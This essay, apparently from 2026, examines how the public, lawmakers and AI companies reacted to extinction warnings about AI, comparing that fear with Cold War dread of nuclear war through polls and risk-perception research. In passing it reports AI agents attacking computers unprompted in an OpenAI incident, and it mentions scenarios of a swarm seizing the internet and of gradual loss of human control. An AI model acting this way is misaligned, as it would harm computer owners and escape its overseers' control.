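Americans agreed more about policy than about the size of the danger. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of the 2,140 adults in the September poll, by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, thought AI was developing too quickly. The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

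People can call a goal important without giving anything up for it. Quinnipiac asked a somewhat harder question, whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent said yes. But slower development isn't much of a sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast. A still harder question would be whether they would accept slower progress in the United States if China did not slow down. In 1982 many people supported a nuclear freeze while suspecting that the Soviet Union would cheat.

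Quinnipiac also asked respondents to choose among four policies on the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The combined 77 percent happens to match the share that favored a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. As with the freeze, supporters may disagree about what they want, because a pause and a slowdown are different policies.

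### What people did

SmarterArticles describes a hypothetical person who reads Hubinger's estimate, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. Many people probably did this. In the 2025 survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

The essay treats this as a puzzle about what such a belief does to people. But one person who gives up a chatbot hardly changes the risk of extinction, and still has emails to write. The same person could, without contradiction, keep using the chatbot and vote for a candidate who promised to regulate AI. This behavior can be explained without denial or numbing, although these polls can't rule them out.

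People who feared AI could not easily act on that fear by voting, because neither party had much of an advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who expected nothing from either the parties or the companies may have seen little point in pressing them.

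Where people did act in large numbers, they mostly opposed data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. On November 3, voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported on the website Political Wire. The news organization Capital B reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes should not be counted as votes against extinction. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found in May, four months before Coxon's post, that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center near them and that 48 percent of all Americans were strongly opposed. The voters resemble the suburban opponents of antimissile rockets in the late 1960s, many of whom were satisfied when the rockets went elsewhere. A data center in another state can train the same AI. Still, if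 enough places refuse data centers, the companies may have to build more slowly, whatever the voters' reasons.

### What governments and companies did

Three days after Coxon's post, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described lawmakers as "frantically seeking answers". Most of those calling for action were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee on AI. According to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), the Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress, while Trump said he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction.

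The House leadership did not share the panic. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow data center bill. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a subject for 2027. One senior Democrat who would not be named said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

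Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. By December 4, according to the newsletter Transformer, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models. None of these had become law. This is only weak evidence that the fear had no effect, because three months is a short time for Congress. After Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze in 1980, the House took about three years to pass even an advisory resolution for one.

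Others went to court. Chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies on September 18, according to the Associated Press, alleging that company leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. On November 12, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen also sued AI companies. Claims Journal reported that the groups wanted a court to block further development of the most advanced models and cited company leaders' own warnings as evidence.

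The United States and China announced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents in September, according to Axios. The channel somewhat resembles the 1963 hotline. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Public fear may have encouraged these talks, but governments have their own reasons to avoid accidents with a rival.

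The clearest change came from the companies. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the kind of access Amodei had promised. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. This was the first and easiest of Amodei's three steps. Coxon may have hastened it, but Amodei wrote that he had come to his view over several months, and he published his detailed plan only four days after Coxon's post.

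People who agreed the danger was grave still disagreed about what to do. Amodei wrote a second essay at the end of November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland, who works on AI forecasting and policy at the AI Futures Project, wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China was far too short to allow this without an agreement.

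### The critics

Some critics think AI companies promote this fear. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could raise a company's value, and strict regulation could protect large companies from smaller competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so they had a good deal to gain from a higher valuation.

This is a poor explanation of Coxon's behavior. He told Mills that he left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares. He still owned part of OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Information wrote that the warning might make Anthropic's sale of shares harder. The suspicion is more reasonable of executives, who stand to gain from both investors and regulators. But a speaker's motives don't determine whether a warning is true. Coxon also told Mills that he had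 not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. The public does not seem very distracted. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They found that headlines about AI catastrophes made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Congress has limited time, however, and a committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on fraud or layoffs. Independent safety standards might help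 with both catastrophic and immediate harms.

Skeptics can also point to earlier warnings about computers. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the secretary of defense, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Cyberattacks have since done billions of dollars of damage, but none has caused destruction on the scale he described. This is some reason to discount the next forecast of disaster, but less reason to dismiss it completely, because Panetta was worried about human attackers, who may hold back for fear of retaliation, while the agents in the OpenAI incident attacked computers without anyone telling them to.

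Amodei's forecast about the internet is easier to check than Hubinger's because it has a date. His 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027. He said only that a swarm "could" have the ability by then, so he could be right even if no swarm used it. But evaluators could test in closed networks how far the agents of 2027 can spread and whether people can remove them.

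## Why nuclear war was easier to dread than advanced AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that most people cannot relate to AI causing human extinction, because nothing in their lives resembles it. They say antinuclear campaigners had an easier task in 1983 than people who want the public to act on AI risk have now. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

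Nuclear war may have been easier to imagine than an AI catastrophe without frightening people more. Most Americans in the 1980s could describe a nuclear war but seldom worried about one, so how easily people could imagine it and how much it frightened them should be considered separately.

### Slovic's two factors

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied fear by asking people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on scales such as how fatal the hazard is, whether people can control their exposure to it, and whether it is new or old. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the best-known account of this research.

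People tend to rate the same hazards as uncontrollable, fatal and likely to kill many people at once. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, combines overlapping ratings like these into a single score. Slovic found that two such scores, or factors, captured most of the differences between hazards. The first, dread, is high for hazards that feel catastrophic, fatal and beyond one's control. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood. The more dread a hazard arouses, the riskier people think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it, while the number of people it kills each year matters much less to these judgments.

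Nuclear war scored extremely high on dread. It is a mixed case on unfamiliarity, because a blast kills at once and physicists understand it well, but fallout is invisible and can kill years later.

Extinction caused by AI, as people like Hubinger describe it, would also be catastrophic, fatal and beyond an ordinary person's control. It would be new, and even experts understand it poorly. If people's ratings followed these descriptions, AI would match nuclear war on dread and exceed it on unfamiliarity. In Slovic's research, an unfamiliar hazard is often more alarming than a familiar one, so his theory gives no reason to expect AI to be less frightening than nuclear war.

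A much larger study casts some doubt on the division into two factors. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on nine scales. Two factors again accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation, but most of that came from the first, which resembled dread. This factor had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people thought each hazard was, where 1 would be a perfect match. Newness correlated with it at least as closely as with the second factor, so unfamiliarity may not be a separate factor.

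A more basic problem is that people's ratings depend on what a label brings to mind. "Nuclear war" refers only to a catastrophe, whereas "artificial intelligence" covers a whole technology, including everyday uses such as correcting spelling. Someone who rates AI as fairly safe may be thinking of a chatbot, and might give a very different answer about a machine that nobody could switch off.

### The same question about both dangers

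Polls that ask about extinction avoid this problem. In 2023 YouGov found that 66 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, compared with 46 percent for AI. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes.

The gap looks wider when people can pick only a few threats. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, cites a 2023 poll in which people picked up to three likely causes of human extinction. About 55 percent picked nuclear war and 17 percent picked AI. Nuclear war was still at 55 percent in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But this kind of question exaggerates the difference, since it leaves out AI for anyone who thinks it is the fourth most likely cause.

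The gap between fear of nuclear weapons and fear of AI is small when the question is about AI taking jobs. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11* (2025), 53.7 percent of Americans were afraid or very afraid of Russia using nuclear weapons, and 49.2 percent were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work.

When pollsters mention both nuclear war and AI, more people are concerned about nuclear war. They may think it is more likely, which would be a difference in belief rather than in how easily they feel dread. In earlier Rethink Priorities research, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. Many people who aren't worried about AI may be among those who gave the lower answer.

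To test whether nuclear war is easier to dread than advanced AI, researchers would need to ask people who think the two catastrophes equally likely how they feel about each. A recent psychology experiment had part of this design, though it was about religion and the apocalypse. According to PsyPost, participants read about one of five kinds of global risk, including geopolitical risks such as nuclear war and technological ones such as unregulated AI. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that belief in the end of the world is common in North America and affects how people respond to such threats. ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project on public views of extinction risks, which runs until 2028, as the first systematic study of its kind.

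### An event, a mechanism and a moment

The most obvious difference between the two dangers is that atomic bombs have destroyed two cities. There are survivors and photographs of the bombings, but no AI system has done anything comparable.

Memories of Hiroshima frightened Americans less than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose. Fear escalated only in 1954, with news of fallout. Trippenbach and colleagues also say the film *The Day After* changed opinion on nuclear weapons, but surveys from 1983 contradict this.

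An event seems to matter to people when they can imagine it happening to their own families. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Americans rarely searched online for "AI extinction", even after prominent scientists warned of it. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides. Parents could easily picture this danger to children, as they could with strontium in milk, but it was a different danger from extinction.

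Their experiment also supports this. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three on each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, perhaps because people already know what such weapons do.

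This method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked one could still persuade people. Wording also mattered, since a single odd message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so the extinction theme may also have scored lower because of how its messages happened to be worded. The experiment took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, which might have changed the result.

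Cold War experts argued about whether a nuclear war would happen, but they agreed about what a hydrogen bomb does to a city. AI experts do not even agree on what to worry about most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them over the five years to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8 percent, while power centralization got 23.5 percent and disinformation 22.1 percent. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5 percent, so even the most popular one got only about twice that. The question was about harm in general, though, and experts might agree more about extinction in particular.

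Experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

Having several possible mechanisms makes a danger harder to picture but not smaller. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in five independent ways, each with a 2 percent chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 10 percent. A single mechanism with a 10 percent chance would be just as dangerous and probably much more frightening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point, that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. However, many things that are hard to conceive of are also improbable.

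Missiles would have arrived within about half an hour, and everyone would have known. People might lose control of AI gradually, by handing it one decision after another, and might never notice a moment to be afraid. This difference holds only in some scenarios. Amodei's swarm taking over the internet would be quite sudden.

Slow, hidden dangers can also frighten people a great deal. Strontium-90 did, partly because scientists could measure it in a particular city's milk and in particular children's teeth. A gradual loss of control over AI might become easier to dread if somebody found an equally simple way to measure it.

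### Enemies, products and makers

Americans who feared nuclear war could direct that fear at a foreign enemy, the Soviet Union. AI companies are mostly domestic and have millions of customers. Having an enemy probably makes a danger easier to dread, but it also affects what frightened people want. Opposition to American nuclear tests shrank when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Fear of a domestic company doesn't have this drawback, since nobody thinks the remedy for a company's dangerous AI is to trust that company more. Congress can also regulate American companies, whereas it had no authority over the Soviet army.

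China plays a role in arguments about AI similar to the Soviet Union's in arguments about nuclear weapons, which weakens the contrast between AI and nuclear war. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. People who fear both AI and China may want their own country to develop AI faster.

Civilians had no everyday use for a hydrogen bomb, but most people who have used chatbots find them helpful, and many expect much more from AI. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) describes a poll of 1,604 Americans in which a majority agreed that AI would open up new possibilities and alleviate suffering. Yet three-quarters thought it incapable of making ethical decisions.

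The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with such a useful tool makes people less afraid of it. MarketingProfs reports that in a YouGov survey from late 2024, 36 percent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Knowing about AI is not the same as using it, and people who are already worried may read more about it, but the figures don't suggest that AI seems harmless to people once they get to know it.

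The atomic scientists who campaigned in 1945 had built the bomb themselves, so the last supposed difference, that outsiders warned about nuclear weapons while the makers of AI warn about AI, is mostly wrong. In Carroll and Lifton's conversation, Lifton gives the scientists' role in building the bomb as a reason their movement was so powerful.

Unlike AI companies, the atomic scientists were not selling the technology they warned about. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticizes AI companies for rehearsing "the day after" a catastrophic cyberattack and taking the story to Congress. He thinks such scenarios are appeals to fear that benefit whoever tells them, and he points out that cybersecurity has a long history of them. In a 1996 exercise, the research organization RAND imagined Iran crippling its neighbors and the United States with cyberattacks. In the real war with Iran, cyberattacks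 have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

This is a good reason for the public to discount what executives say, but many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI were independent of the industry. The statement called for making this risk a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 percent of 1,001 American voters surveyed in July 2023 agreed with the statement, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

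### How much of the claim survives

People seldom felt much about nuclear war either, and by 1969 hardly any Americans named it among the country's main problems. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll from May and June 2026 in which 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 percent put AI among their two top issues. The questions differ, but AI was apparently on people's minds at least as much that spring as nuclear war had been in quiet years such as 1969, though much less than war was in 1959.

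People can also picture dangerous AI. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, point to a long history of killer AI in films. But these films may not do much to make people dread AI. Nuclear war films showed missiles that existed, whereas a person who pictures a killer robot from a film may also conclude that the danger is fictional.

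Fear of AI has also risen without a catastrophe, at least among liberals. If dread required a Hiroshima, this should not have happened.

The evidence mostly supports the claim that nuclear war was easier to imagine than an AI catastrophe. Nuclear war had one agreed mechanism and a terrible example, and the message experiment suggests that concrete dangers move people more. The evidence that nuclear war was also easier to dread is much weaker. When asked in 2023, more people were concerned about nuclear war than about AI, but nobody has shown that they dreaded it more than an AI catastrophe they considered equally likely. The difference between the two threats also can't explain why most people are calm about AI, because most people were calm about nuclear war too.

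### Pairing a warning with an action

Frightening messages about health work better when they recommend a step that people believe will help. This lesson should carry over to AI, because the effect depends on whether people believe action will work, whatever the danger. The support is only moderate, because the same research found very small effects for social and environmental issues. The experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues does not settle whether the lesson applies to AI, because it compared themes and styles of message, not messages with and without a believable remedy.

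People in the focus groups cared a lot about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Survivalists in the 1980s similarly prepared in private for a nuclear war they did not expect to influence. A campaign about jobs could therefore frighten people into retraining instead of acting politically.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to build support for regulating AI by talking about jobs and children, and hope this will also reduce the more extreme risks. The nuclear test ban shows how that plan could fail. It satisfied parents who were worried about fallout in milk, but the arsenals kept growing. Laws to protect children from chatbots could likewise be well worth having and still do nothing about superintelligence. The plan would work better if the same measure addressed both the everyday concerns and the extreme risks,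 as independent safety testing might.

Campaigners could also mention extinction without distracting people from those other concerns, judging by Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. According to DIZH, the experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain.

### The short life of a shock

The extra attention that *The Day After* brought to nuclear war faded within weeks. Attention depends on how salient a threat is, and this is true of threats other than nuclear war. Concern about AI ending humanity seems to have faded once already, from 46 percent in YouGov's 2023 polling to 36 percent in late 2024, even though AI systems became much more capable in between.

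The lesson applies to single shocks, but from 1954 to 1963 alarming events came one after another, and public attention to the nuclear danger stayed high for most of that time. AI could follow either pattern. If Coxon's resignation was a single shock, concern should fall back by the spring of 2027, unless new incidents renew it. A pollster could test this by repeating the September questions word for word.

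### Calling people's calm "denial"

Diagnosing calm people with denial takes the danger for granted whatever the technology is, so this lesson carries over completely.

People already make the same mistake about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records several speakers who think researchers avoid the subject because it is unsettling. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and suggest that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. That might explain why the extinction messages did badly, but they would also have done badly if people had considered them calmly and found them unconvincing.

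Skeptics do this too. Other speakers in *Why They Disagree* attribute fear of AI to science fiction or to anxiety about losing status. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, defines the condition as fear that comes from not understanding or controlling AI well enough. That definition makes it easy to treat worried people as ignorant, and it poorly fits an alignment researcher like Hubinger. He may be wrong about the danger, but diagnosing him with anxiety wouldn't show that he is.

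### Is hope in AI a kind of nuclearism?

In nuclearism, terror of a weapon turns into dependence on it. This does not seem to have happened to most people who have hopes for AI. They like a tool that helps them at work, or have read that it may help cure diseases. The poll Weimer describes shows that many of them also distrust AI, and people seldom distrust the morals of something they worship. Their hopes for cures are closer to the hopes people once had for cheap atomic power than to faith in the bomb.

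A closer parallel to deterrence is the belief that only a more powerful AI, in the right hands, can protect people from dangerous AI. Both treat the feared thing as the source of safety. Like deterrence, this belief could be correct. Defenders may need strong AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do.

As with nuclear strategists, it is useful to ask whether believers change their minds when something goes wrong. Laurence found almost every new bomb reassuring. Amodei, by contrast, gave one of the summer's incidents as a reason to slow down, which a person with blind faith would not do. But he is only one executive, and his company is still building more powerful models. Researchers could ask people at several AI companies to write down now which incidents would make them less confident, then check back with them after the next incident.
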